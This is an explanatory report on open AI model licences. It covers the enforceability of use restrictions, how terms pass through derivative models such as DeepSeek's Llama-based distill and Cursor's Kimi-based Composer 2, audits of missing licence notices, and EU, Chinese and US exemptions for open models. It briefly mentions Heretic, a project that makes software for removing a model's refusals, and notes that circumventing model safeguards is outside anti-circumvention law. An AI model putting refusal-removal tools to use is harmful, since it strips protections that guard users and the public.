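| Ban on harmful uses | Probably enforceable | May survive, because the claim concerns the purpose of the use | Uncertain, though public policy favours enforcement |
| Non-commercial or payment term | Almost certainly enforceable | At risk if the use consists of copying | At risk |
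| Ban on training rival models | More likely enforceable | Probably preempted | Probably preempted |

The ban on training rivals is the weakest restriction because it closely resembles Genius's claim. A company that owns no copyright in its model's answers is trying to control who copies those answers and what the copiers make from them. Henderson and Lemley add that many AI companies defend their own training on other people's work as fair use, which makes them unsympathetic claimants. Competition law could also invalidate a term that forbids customers to compete.

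Their analysis covers only US law. After *Ryanair v PR Aviation*, a European court could enforce terms that the Second Circuit would reject. Chae and colleagues accept the doubts about copyright and consent but reply that a policy can influence behaviour through shared standards and hosting sites even when nobody goes to court.

#### Whether anyone would notice

Commercial limits are the easiest to monitor because a company with hundreds of millions of users can't hide its products, though it may not be obvious which model a product contains. Harmful uses are much harder to detect because a message or picture rarely shows which model produced it.

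Licence labels disappear as people modify and republish models. In 19.3 per cent of the conflicting licence chains that Ajibode and colleagues found, someone had replaced a licence that has AI use restrictions with one that does not. In another 44.7 per cent, someone had replaced a non-commercial licence with one that allows commercial use. Later users may never learn that a restriction existed.

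#### Who can sue, and for what

Normally only the developer can sue for breach of its licence, because a person whom a user harasses or defrauds isn't a party to it. Henderson and Lemley think that neither the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act nor the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, both US laws, would give the developer a further claim. The first is an anti-hacking law and doesn't cover misuse of something a person was allowed to access, as the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The second forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, but the Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that getting past a model's safeguards doesn't count as breaking such a lock.

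A developer that wins a contract claim must still show a loss to recover substantial damages, which is difficult if it gave the model away. It can ask a court to order the user to stop, or it can terminate the licence. Llama 4's licence ends on breach, but termination has little effect on someone who didn't need permission to run the weights. The OpenRAIL licence on Stable Diffusion and Google's terms for Gemma reserve a right to restrict usage "remotely or otherwise", but neither developer can disable a copy on someone else's computer.

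### One breach from start to finish

Suppose an American developer publishes a language model under its own licence, which bans harassment. Everyone who downloads the model from the official page must click to accept the licence. A debt collection company downloads the model and uses it to send borrowers hundreds of threatening messages a day.

The developer learns of this only after a former employee of the company tells a journalist which model it used. The developer's lawyers first consider a copyright claim, but they would have to persuade a court that the weights have a human author and that a ban on harassment is connected to copying. They probably choose a contract claim instead. The company clicked to accept the terms, and because the claim concerns threats to borrowers, it has a reasonable chance of surviving preemption.

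The developer may therefore win a court order barring the company from using the model. But the developer is unlikely to recover much money, because the model was free and the borrowers suffered the harm. By the time the court rules, the company could have switched to a similar model under the MIT license, which does not restrict how the model is used.

The developer's position is worse if the company got the model from a hobbyist who had uploaded a compressed copy without the licence. The company never agreed to any terms, so it has no contract with the developer. The developer could sue the hobbyist for leaving out the licence, but a court would be unlikely to award much, and the lawsuit would not stop the messages.

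The borrowers have a better claim in both cases. A 1977 US law forbids debt collectors from harassing people and lets victims sue for damages. They don't need to know which model wrote the messages or what its licence prohibited. Henderson and Lemley draw the same conclusion more generally, and want legislation rather than private terms to distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones.

### What enforcement there has been

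As of early 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its terms on responsible use, despite clear evidence of misuse. Meta came closest in 2023, when it sent copyright takedown requests to sites hosting the leaked weights of its first Llama model. It gave up as copies spread and people began to contest the requests.

Companies with closed models can enforce their restrictions more easily because they control users' accounts and can close them without going to court. In January 2024, OpenAI banned a developer that had made a chatbot imitating the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips.

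In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to create sexual images of people without their consent. The suit relied on California's law on unfair business practices rather than on the models' licences.

Meta has since sent a legal notice to Heretic, a small volunteer project that makes software for removing a model's refusals and had published modified versions of Llama. According to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*, the notice came by email, and the project removed the Llama versions from every repository it controlled. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* reports that the specific legal claims were not fully public, but considers a link with the Llama licence likely.

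The episode shows that a notice can work without a court ruling, at least against people who can't afford a lawsuit, but not that Meta would have won. The notice also didn't remove copies that other people had already downloaded, or stop them from using Heretic's software on Llama themselves.

Publicity can also make a company respond to a licence question. Within days of the launch of Cursor's Composer 2 in March 2026, users found that it was built on Kimi K2.5, which Cursor had not disclosed. This raised the question of whether Cursor had complied with Moonshot's display rule. Cursor acknowledged the model, and Moonshot then said Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partner, so there was no dispute to take to court.

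### What restrictions can still achieve

A restriction can be useful even if a court might not enforce it. Hosting sites set their own rules, so they can remove a model that breaks its parent model's terms without waiting for a court judgment. Chae and colleagues suggest that sites also let users report misuse, require people to acknowledge safety information before downloading a model, and display well-documented models more prominently. Like removal, these measures would mostly affect casual users.

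Restrictions influence established companies most. A company's lawyers read the licence before it builds a product, its customers may ask for proof that it complies, and a public dispute could cost more than using a different model. This caution helps commercial thresholds most, because they apply to a few large, visible businesses. The developer can also offer these businesses a paid licence that removes doubt about whether their use is allowed.

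Because of the same caution, bans on harmful uses deter the wrong people. A hospital may reject a model because its licence forbids medical advice, while a fraudster ignores the licence. Newman and Sawicki, who studied the terms of 86 generative AI tools, cite earlier research showing that terms can deter people even when the law has made those terms void. They therefore recommend penalties for companies that overuse one-sided terms. Their study covers terms that providers impose on users, but an unenforceable clause in a model licence could deter a careful user in the same way.

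A developer who still wants restrictions should put them in the licence itself and ask users to click to accept it before downloading the model. Each ban should describe specific conduct, preferably conduct that is already illegal, because honest users can't tell what a phrase such as "harmful content" covers. A revenue limit should specify an amount and a measurement date. These restrictions don't make a dangerous model safe to publish, so the developer should disregard them when deciding whether to release the weights.

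A business that clicked to accept a model's licence should treat the terms as binding, even if a court might later strike some of them out. If the terms forbid something the business plans to do, choosing a model under Apache-2.0 or MIT is usually cheaper than testing those terms in court.

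## Passing the terms on when a model is modified or built into a product

Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model and ships the result has to follow the licence terms of everything they started from. In software development, a package manager such as npm or Maven downloads the libraries a program needs and records each one, so a developer can compile a list of their licences. Hugging Face has no equivalent. Ajibode and colleagues explain that people who upload a model enter its parent model, licence and method of modification by hand, and often leave these fields blank.

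Developers can also derive a model from one that is itself derived from another. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), such models account for 7 per cent of model downloads on Hugging Face.

### The procedure

1. **Identify the base model and its ancestors.** Follow the links on each model card back to a model that somebody trained from scratch, and record the exact versions. For example, Cross points out that when NVIDIA adopted OpenMDW for future releases, earlier models in the same families did not automatically move to that licence.
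2. **Identify the datasets.** Include those used for the new fine-tuning and any that the ancestors' developers disclose. If another model generated a dataset, check that model's terms on outputs.
3. **Read the licence files as well as the labels.** A label is only what the uploader entered on the model's page. Oderinwale and colleagues found 55 models with one licence in the label and a different one named in the model card. If the two disagree, ask the developer or follow the stricter terms.
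4. **List the duties and what triggers each one.** Some apply only to people who distribute copies, while others also apply to hosted services.
5. **Check that one release can satisfy all the duties.** If the base model's licence forbids commercial use, for instance, no licence on the new version makes it suitable for a paid product.
6. **Include the notices.** Put the licence texts and notices in the same folder as the weights, and repeat them in the product's documentation.

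Whether a company must pass on a model's licence terms often depends on how its product delivers the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers distributes no copy, so MIT and Apache-2.0 do not require it to pass on notices. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence (2024) also covers any "product or service" that contains the model, so a company whose product runs Llama 3.1 on its own servers would have to display "Built with Llama".

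### A DeepSeek model on a Llama base

In January 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which it made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 800,000 examples curated with its own model, R1. The model card, which the hosting company DeepInfra reproduces in *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B*, places the weights under the MIT licence and adds that the model comes from a Llama model "originally licensed under llama3.3 license".

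Meta's terms still apply, although the word "originally" could suggest otherwise, because they extend to derivative works and DeepSeek can license only its own contribution. On the day of the release, Willison (2025) doubted in *DeepSeek-R1 and exploring DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B* that an MIT label could be right for a model built on Llama.

Suppose a company fine-tunes the 70B model on a public dataset of bicycle-repair questions licensed under CC BY 4.0, which requires attribution. It then ships the new weights inside a program for repair shops. The table lists the company's duties, including those under Meta's *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement*.

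| What the company uses | Terms | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Llama 3.3 licence (December 2024) | Supply the agreement, include Meta's one-sentence notice in a "Notice" text file, display "Built with Llama", begin the new model's name with "Llama", and follow Meta's use policy |
| DeepSeek's fine-tuning | MIT | Include DeepSeek's copyright notice and the MIT text |
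| The 800,000 examples from R1 | MIT on R1, which allows distillation | Nothing, because the company doesn't distribute them |
| The bicycle-repair dataset | CC BY 4.0 | Credit the authors if the product includes the data; a credit in the model card is sensible anyway |
| The company's own fine-tuning | The company's choice | Avoid any term that contradicts Meta's |

These duties are compatible because the MIT licence lets people add restrictions. The company can ship the model under Meta's terms and include DeepSeek's notice, but it can't ship it under MIT alone.

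DeepSeek doesn't seem to have met all of Meta's terms itself. The model's name contains "Llama" but begins with "DeepSeek". A listing of DeepSeek's published files from about a month after the release shows no Notice file and only one licence file. That file is 1.06 kilobytes, about the length of the MIT text and far too short to include Meta's agreement. DeepSeek may have had separate permission from Meta, but that wouldn't necessarily cover anyone else.

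It is less clear what Meta could do if the bicycle company ignored its terms. The company downloaded the model from DeepSeek's page and never clicked to accept Meta's agreement, so Meta would probably need a copyright in the weights to enforce them. But complying requires only a name, a line of text and some extra files, which is much less trouble than a dispute.

The repair shops have fewer obligations, because people who receive Llama as part of an "integrated end user product" are exempt from section 2 of the agreement, which contains the limit on very large companies.

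The company could also have avoided most of these duties by choosing a different base. DeepSeek released four similar models, with up to 32 billion parameters, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. According to the same model card, those bases were under Apache-2.0, so someone who builds on them must include notices but has no naming rule, display duty or use policy to follow.

Llama's terms also differ slightly between versions. The Llama 3 agreement requires a derivative model's name to begin with "Llama 3". From Llama 3.1 onwards, the name only has to begin with "Llama". One developer on Hugging Face includes the Llama 3 agreement in a derivative model's notice file. Commercial products can pass on the terms in their documentation, as the security company CrowdStrike does by reproducing Meta's Llama 3.1 agreement.

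### How often licence texts and notices are missing

In February 2026 Jewitt and colleagues published the largest check of whether people include these texts. They started with the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 and kept those that had at least one "like", along with their ancestors. Of these, they kept only models whose pages, or whose ancestors' pages, named a training dataset. They then searched GitHub for Python programs that load one of the models, and dropped projects that no user had starred. This produced 124,278 chains, each linking a dataset to a model to an application.

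The researchers checked for licence texts in the chains whose three parts all had an MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause label. They ran the program ScanCode on the licence, notice and readme files, and counted a licence text as present if at least 90 per cent of it was there.

| | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,015 datasets on Hugging Face | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| 4,077 models on Hugging Face | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
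| 16,408 applications on GitHub | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Of the models, 95.8 per cent did not include the text of the licence named on their label. Large organisations did no better. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent publishers, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, only seven had both a licence text and a copyright notice.

The difference between the two sites probably comes from their design. GitHub is organised around files, and a licence file in the main folder is standard practice there. On Hugging Face, people usually enter the licence as a line of metadata at the top of the model card. Incomplete licensing also occurs in software packages, but less often. Jewitt and colleagues cite an earlier study that found it in 7.3 per cent of npm packages and 14.9 per cent of Maven packages.

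The researchers also checked whether people keep the notices when they reuse a model. They started with the few models that had both a licence text and a copyright notice, then searched for the same notice in the applications that load those models. They found it in 121 of 2,104 model-to-application links, or 5.75 per cent. The dataset's notice was kept in 16 of 58 dataset-to-model links.

The 5.75 per cent figure is a share of links, not of applications, so it doesn't measure how many applications comply. The search could also miss reworded notices. More importantly, the researchers looked for code that loads a model, which doesn't prove that the application's developer distributed the model. Such a program often names the model and fetches the weights from Hugging Face when someone runs it. The MIT condition applies to "all copies or substantial portions of the Software", so a developer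 who distributes no copy of the weights doesn't have to include the notice.

### Whether a missing text leaves users without a licence

Jewitt and colleagues, who say they are not lawyers, warn of a risk that people who rely on a label alone have no permission at all, because the permission and its conditions are in the licence text.

The risk is small when a developer labels its own model "MIT" but leaves out the licence text. Anyone can look up the text, and a court would probably treat the label as a public statement that people may use the model on those terms. The developer isn't breaking its own licence, because an owner doesn't need permission to distribute its own work. Someone who redistributes the model can add the standard text and, if there is no copyright notice to preserve, name the developer and link to the original page.

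The risk is greater when the uploader doesn't own the model. If a hobbyist compresses a Llama model and labels the result MIT, Meta's terms still apply. Adding the full MIT text wouldn't change that, because the hobbyist has no authority to grant the permissions in it. The DeepSeek repository had an MIT licence file but lacked Meta's terms. The audit therefore measures whether the paperwork is complete, not whether it is correct.

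A distributor who removes existing notices is in the weakest position. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, the court treated such notice requirements as conditions of the copyright permission. In 2024, a Paris appeal court ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay substantial damages for breaching the GPL. Both cases concerned software, so whether they apply to a model depends on whether copyright protects its weights. Even if it does, people who receive a copy without the notices are probably still licensed, because the MIT licence gives permission to anyone who obtains a copy.

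### Restrictions that disappear downstream

Developers also drop restrictive terms when they build models into applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced popular models into about 136,000 GitHub repositories and compared each model's licence with the application's. They classed 35.5 per cent of 362,424 links between a model and an application as violations. In most of these, a model with a machine-learning licence, such as Llama's or a RAIL, was used in an application under a permissive licence. Only 0.4 per cent of links from such models led to an application that also had a machine-learning licence, whereas 25.3 per cent of links from copyleft models led to a copyleft application.

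The 35.5 per cent figure depends heavily on the researchers' rules. When they applied the European Commission's compatibility table to the same links, the rate fell to 3.2 per cent, and a table from an earlier study gave 1.1 per cent. The researchers say, correctly, that those tables omit the special duties in machine-learning licences. But a programmer can lawfully release their own code under MIT and use a Llama model with it, provided they pass on Meta's terms for the model. The application's licence doesn't show whether they did so, or whether they distributed the weights at all. The 35.5 per cent figure is better evidence that permissively licensed programs often use restricted models than that a third of these uses are unlawful.

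Licence changes between a model and its direct descendants are more informative, because a fine-tuned model usually contains its parent's weights in altered form. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found different licences in 15 per cent. The changes were mostly from company licences and RAILs to permissive and copyleft ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, changed most often to Apache-2.0 or MIT, although it requires people to pass on its terms.

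Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness is an equally plausible explanation, because someone who lets a program write the model card may never have considered the licence. Laufer and colleagues also found that about 30 per cent of derivative models had cards with wording that suggested automatic generation, and that the card for a derivative model was, on average, about half as long as its parent's.

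A developer can choose a new licence for a version of an MIT model, so not every change of licence breaks the parent model's terms. In *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) found what they call licence drift in 8.05 per cent of fine-tuning links, and no licence information for 56.67 per cent of adapters. Their overall figure, that 55.46 per cent of 908,449 models had compliance risks or metadata problems, therefore combines possible violations with blank fields.

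Licences change along software dependency chains too. Oderinwale and colleagues examined more than 9.3 million packages in five software ecosystems. In 12.3 to 57.4 per cent of dependencies, depending on the ecosystem, the package had a more permissive licence than the library it relied on. The most common case in npm, Maven and Cargo was an MIT package that depended on an Apache-2.0 library.

Combining a software library with other code is normally harmless because the library remains a separate component with its own licence. Nobody can separate a fine-tuned model from its parent in this way, so the licence terms for the whole chain of models have to accompany the combined file. An adapter published alone is an exception because it remains separate from the parent model.

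### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Cursor's use of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in Composer 2 came to light in March 2026 because a developer noticed a Kimi identifier in a response from Cursor's API, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*.

eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that, according to Cursor's Lee Robinson, only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base model. That may explain why Cursor regarded Composer 2 as its own product, but it doesn't affect the duty to display Kimi's name, because Moonshot's clause covers derivative works and has no exception for extensive further training.

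Moonshot said Cursor had authorised access through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. A separate agreement can replace the public terms, so the missing name doesn't prove that Cursor broke the licence. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger still acknowledged that the launch post had left out Kimi, and promised to be clearer about the origins of future models. A developer who gets a model through a hosting company should ask for written confirmation of which terms apply.

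Customers may want to know a product's base model for reasons unrelated to copyright. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that Cursor planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*). Businesses with similar concerns can't check a product whose developer doesn't disclose its base model.

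### What automated tools can catch

Some tools recognise licence texts. ScanCode's database, for example, has a separate entry for Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025). A tool that only looked for the MIT text would miss that licence's display requirement.

Other tools compare the licences along a chain. LicenseRec, from the 2025 study by Jewitt and colleagues, could suggest a compatible licence for the application in 86.4 per cent of the links it had classed as violations. Adopting the suggested licence resolves the conflict between labels, but the developer still has to include the notices. The tool also can't help when the problem is in a component. If a model was trained on non-commercial data, the only solution for a commercial product under the researchers' rules is to use a different model.

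Han and colleagues' system can trace a restriction on a model back to its source, for example to Llama 3 several steps earlier. It covers fine-tuning, merging, compression and adapters, but not distillation. The researchers describe its results as indications of risk rather than legal findings.

A bill of materials lists a product's components with their versions, origins and licences. Two standards for software, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have extensions for models and datasets. The blank fields on Hugging Face leave gaps in these lists.

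Ajibode and colleagues trained a program to predict the missing entries from a model's tags and its configuration file, which describes the network's design. The predictions increased the number of licence chains they could trace from 60,965 to 131,356. This is useful for studying Hugging Face as a whole and for finding models that need a closer look. But the program only predicts which licence a model probably has, and only the owner can grant one, so a company shouldn't enter a predicted licence in a bill of materials as fact.

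| Problem | Whether a tool can catch it |
|---|---|
| The licence file is missing | Yes |
| The label and the licence file disagree | Yes, if the tool reads both |
| A declared parent has stricter terms | Yes |
| The uploader didn't declare the parent | Sometimes, by comparing weights or behaviour |
| The developer distilled another model | Rarely |
| The uploader had no right to grant the licence | Only if the records show a conflicting parent |
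| The owner gave separate permission | No |
| "Built with Llama" isn't prominent enough | No |

A bill of materials is easiest to write during fine-tuning, while the developer still knows which files went into the model. For a small release, a text file is enough if it lists the exact version of the base model, the datasets, the licence of each, the date of download and any separate permission. Saving a copy of each licence file also helps, because the original page sometimes changes or disappears.

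## Claiming the legal exemptions for open source AI

A model's licence can also change its developer's legal obligations. The EU's AI Act (2024) exempts developers of open source models from some paperwork, China's draft export rules of October 2026 exclude technology that is already open, and a US vetting scheme excludes open-weight models. Each has its own test of openness, so meeting the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) is neither necessary nor sufficient to qualify.

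### Which models need the EU exemption

The AI Act imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is a model that can perform a wide range of tasks. The provider is normally the developer, even if another company hosts the files. Uploading weights to a public site counts as placing the model on the EU market. The European Commission explained how it interprets these rules in its July 2025 guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces. The guidelines don't bind courts, but the Commission enforces this part of the Act, so a developer who departs from them risks enforcement action.

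A developer should start by estimating how many operations the training took. Below about 10^23 operations, the Commission doesn't normally presume that a model is general-purpose, so the developer doesn't need the exemption. Above 10^25, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the exemption isn't available.

A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V3, the base for V3.2, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25, well above the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

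The exemption is meant to avoid requiring transparency that an open release already provides. But publishing a dangerous model's weights doesn't make the model less dangerous. Under *Recital 104*, an open licence is therefore not enough to exempt a systemic-risk model from the Act's duties. Its provider must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can also order a recall, though this has little effect on weights that have already been published.

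Someone who fine-tunes another developer's model becomes a provider only if they change it significantly. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A company that fine-tunes a Llama model on bicycle-repair questions would use far less than that. Cursor probably exceeded the threshold with Composer 2, given how much further training it said it had done. A company that becomes a provider this way has to document only its own changes and data.

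### What the licence must allow

Developers can claim the exemption only if they release the model under a "free and open-source licence" that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it.

| Right | What the guidelines require | What the developer may still impose |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Anyone interested can get the model without paying | Reasonable security checks, if they don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country |
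| Use | The developer won't use its intellectual property to restrict use or charge for it | Attribution, share-alike terms and some safety terms |
| Modification | Anyone can change the model without paying | Share-alike terms on the result |
| Distribution | People can pass on the original and their own versions | Attribution and share-alike terms |

The guidelines list four kinds of term that disqualify a licence: those that allow only non-commercial or research use, bans on redistribution, restrictions that depend on the number of users, and requirements to buy a separate licence for particular commercial uses.

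The rule on safety restrictions is less clear. One paragraph of the guidelines says a licence should allow use with no restrictions except those on attribution and share-alike distribution. A later paragraph lets developers restrict uses that pose "a significant risk to public safety, security, or fundamental rights", provided the restrictions are proportionate to the risk and use objective, non-discriminatory criteria. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) treats these safety terms as permitted. That is the better reading because the later paragraph would otherwise have no effect.

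The guidelines also describe open source licensing as making "use of copyright", which fits poorly if copyright does not protect model weights. The Commission is unlikely to refuse the exemption for that reason, because it defines a licence broadly as a grant of permissions on stated terms.

### Payment and personal data

The developer also can't charge for the model, a limit that free software rules don't have. The Commission counts several less direct arrangements as payment too:

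- free academic use combined with fees for commercial or large-scale use
- support that users must buy to get access, or without which the model doesn't work
- hosting the model only on the developer's own site, if people have to pay for access or see paid advertisements there

Developers can offer optional services, including a paid premium version, as long as people can still use the open model freely. Transactions between microenterprises don't count as payment. Selling a separate licence alongside the AGPL should also be allowed, because anyone can use the AGPL version commercially without paying. The guidelines don't discuss this arrangement, and their mention of "dual licensing" may cause confusion.

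Collecting personal data counts as payment unless the developer needs the data strictly for security and gains nothing commercially. Having people tick a box to accept the licence before downloading makes it more enforceable and shouldn't cause a problem, but the developer could lose the exemption by using a form that adds their email addresses to a marketing list.

### What the developer must publish, and which duties remain

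The developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage. The usage information includes the types of input and output, the model's capabilities and limits, and what people need to build it into a system. A good model card and working inference code would cover most of this.

The table shows what the developer gains. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the documentation and copyright duties, and Article 54 covers representatives.

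| Duty | Exempt open model | Other general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation on training and testing for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |

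The two remaining duties concern information that open weights don't reveal. The copyright policy must cover how the developer identifies and respects rightholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. The training summary must follow the Commission's template. *Open Source and AI*, by inno3, calls the Act's exclusion of free and open systems "largely formal" because these duties remain.

The Act has a separate exemption for complete AI systems released under free and open source licences. It doesn't cover high-risk systems, prohibited practices, or systems subject to the Act's transparency rules, such as chatbots whose users must be told that they are talking to a machine. A company that builds a medical product on an exempt model must therefore meet the rules for its own product, possibly without documentation from the model's developer.

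These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its November 2025 proposal to amend the Act was mainly about high-risk systems and did not change the exemption in Article 53. The Commission plans to revise the guidelines as it gains experience and courts issue rulings, so developers should check the current version before each release.

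### Three licences put through the test

Apache-2.0 qualifies as an open-source licence for the exemptions because it allows every use and its notice conditions are a form of attribution. The developer must still publish the required information, provide the model without charge, and keep it below the systemic-risk threshold.

A licence with a user threshold, such as Llama 4's, does not qualify for the exemptions, even though the threshold affects very few companies. The guidelines give almost exactly this example of a disqualifying term. Mistral's licence for Devstral 2 has a revenue limit and should fail for the same reason.

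Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 is harder to classify. It lets large businesses use the model but requires them to display the model's name. The licence could qualify if the Commission regards that duty as attribution, but not if the Commission regards it as a restriction triggered by scale.

**A Responsible AI Licence (RAIL)** might qualify for the exemptions, depending on which uses it forbids. A ban on making sexual images of children is clearly proportionate. The licence on the first Stable Diffusion model is more doubtful because it also forbids all medical advice, even if a doctor has checked it. It also reserves a right to restrict usage remotely, which is hard to reconcile with a guarantee that the developer won't use its rights to restrict use. The guidelines don't explain whether one excessive ban disqualifies the whole licence, but it is safer for a developer to assume that it does.

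#### When a safety restriction costs the developer its exemption

Suppose a small American company publishes a language model that sometimes gets drug doses wrong, so it bans all medical use in the licence. The ban would stop a patient from asking about doses, but it would also stop a hospital from using the model to shorten appointment letters. The Commission could reasonably decide that the ban is broader than the risk requires. The company would then have to prepare both sets of documentation and appoint an EU representative. A competitor that released the same model under Apache-2.0, which does not restrict how the model is used, would have none of these duties.

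This result follows from the exemption's purpose, even though it looks perverse. The EU gives developers lighter duties in return for letting others use their models freely, and a developer who restricts use offers less in return. The extra duties are also modest, because a careful developer will already have written much of the documentation. The company could limit its ban to automated decisions about doses, or use Apache-2.0 and put a prominent warning in the model card. The second option gives up little protection, because licence bans do little to deter malicious users.

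### How the results differ from the OSAID

| Release | EU exemption | OSAID |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Probably | Probably |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Probably, unless the Commission finds a systemic risk | No |
| Llama 4 | No | No |
| A model under a RAIL with narrow safety bans | Possibly | No |
| A fully documented, freely licensed model above 10^25 operations | No | Yes |

DeepSeek-V3.2 does not meet the OSAID because it lacks training code and a full account of its data, but the AI Act requires neither. As inno3 points out, the Act's definition does not guarantee access to training data or that people can replicate the model in practice. The OSI wants people to be able to study and rebuild a system, while the Act mostly requires that they can obtain and adapt it.

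The RAIL row reflects a disagreement over principle, since the Commission accepts a few restrictions on use and the OSI accepts none. A developer who claims the exemption for a RAIL model should therefore state that the model has a RAIL license, instead of just calling it open source.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The announcement excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open source releases or academic papers, so the exemption depends more on whether a technology is already public than on its licence.

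According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the draft would restrict the core technology of any large model that used at least 10^26 training operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but also qualifies because it ranks in the top ten. The open versions of the Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek models would not be restricted because they are already public, but ERNIE 5.0 would be because it is closed.

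The exclusion doesn't cover weights that a developer has yet to publish. 谢 and 黄 (2026) explain in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, that an open source release of restricted technology would count as an export but receive an automatic licence, in most cases as soon as the developer reports it. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would also count as an export, though some lower-risk installations would get automatic licences. Offering the model through an app or programming interface wouldn't count as an export.

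An automatic licence places little burden on a developer, but it gives the government advance notice of a release. The government would also find it easier to tighten an existing procedure than to create one later. Tightening is a realistic possibility, because Chinese officials had already talked to companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Xi Jinping called for both openness and control in the same July speech, and concludes that China hasn't yet decided how to balance them.

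The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies, including licences for use abroad, since the day of the announcement. An open licence permits use everywhere, so a Chinese developer about to publish a model that meets one of the tests should ask the ministry whether it has to register.

People outside China who have already downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it under its licence. Its successor may not be open, so a business that depends on the model should keep its own copy of the weights.

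### US federal rules

The US has no general exemption for open source AI, but its export rules have long excluded most published software and technology. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that controlled exports of the most advanced closed model weights and exempted open ones. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, before most of the requirements had taken effect.

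Export controls are poorly suited to weights that anyone can download. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its closed models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone, which it could do only because the weights were on servers it controlled. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once a developer has published the weights, controls can work only at particular chokepoints.

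A newer federal scheme favours open models more directly. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' cybersecurity risks before release. According to three people familiar with the policy, cited in Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026), the framework would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. The White House hadn't published the framework, so developers couldn't check how it defined either term. Officials might still review an open-weight model if its capabilities improved sharply, according to 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026).

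#### The restriction that Washington did not adopt

The exemption came only weeks after the government had considered limiting access to Chinese models, most of them open-weight. ChinaTechNews's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes discussions of procurement limits, security warnings and regulatory pressure. In 2025, the Commerce Department had also examined whether to put several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List. A listing would restrict exports to those laboratories but wouldn't in itself forbid anyone from downloading their weights, so the article overstates the direct legal effect when it suggests that a listing would effectively block American access to their technology. Many businesses would still stop using the models as a precaution.

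*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, by mid-October, the U.S. government had neither imposed a general ban nor put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation. This may have changed soon afterwards, since Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) carried an objection from China's commerce ministry on 21 October. A company that wants to work with a Chinese developer should check the current lists.

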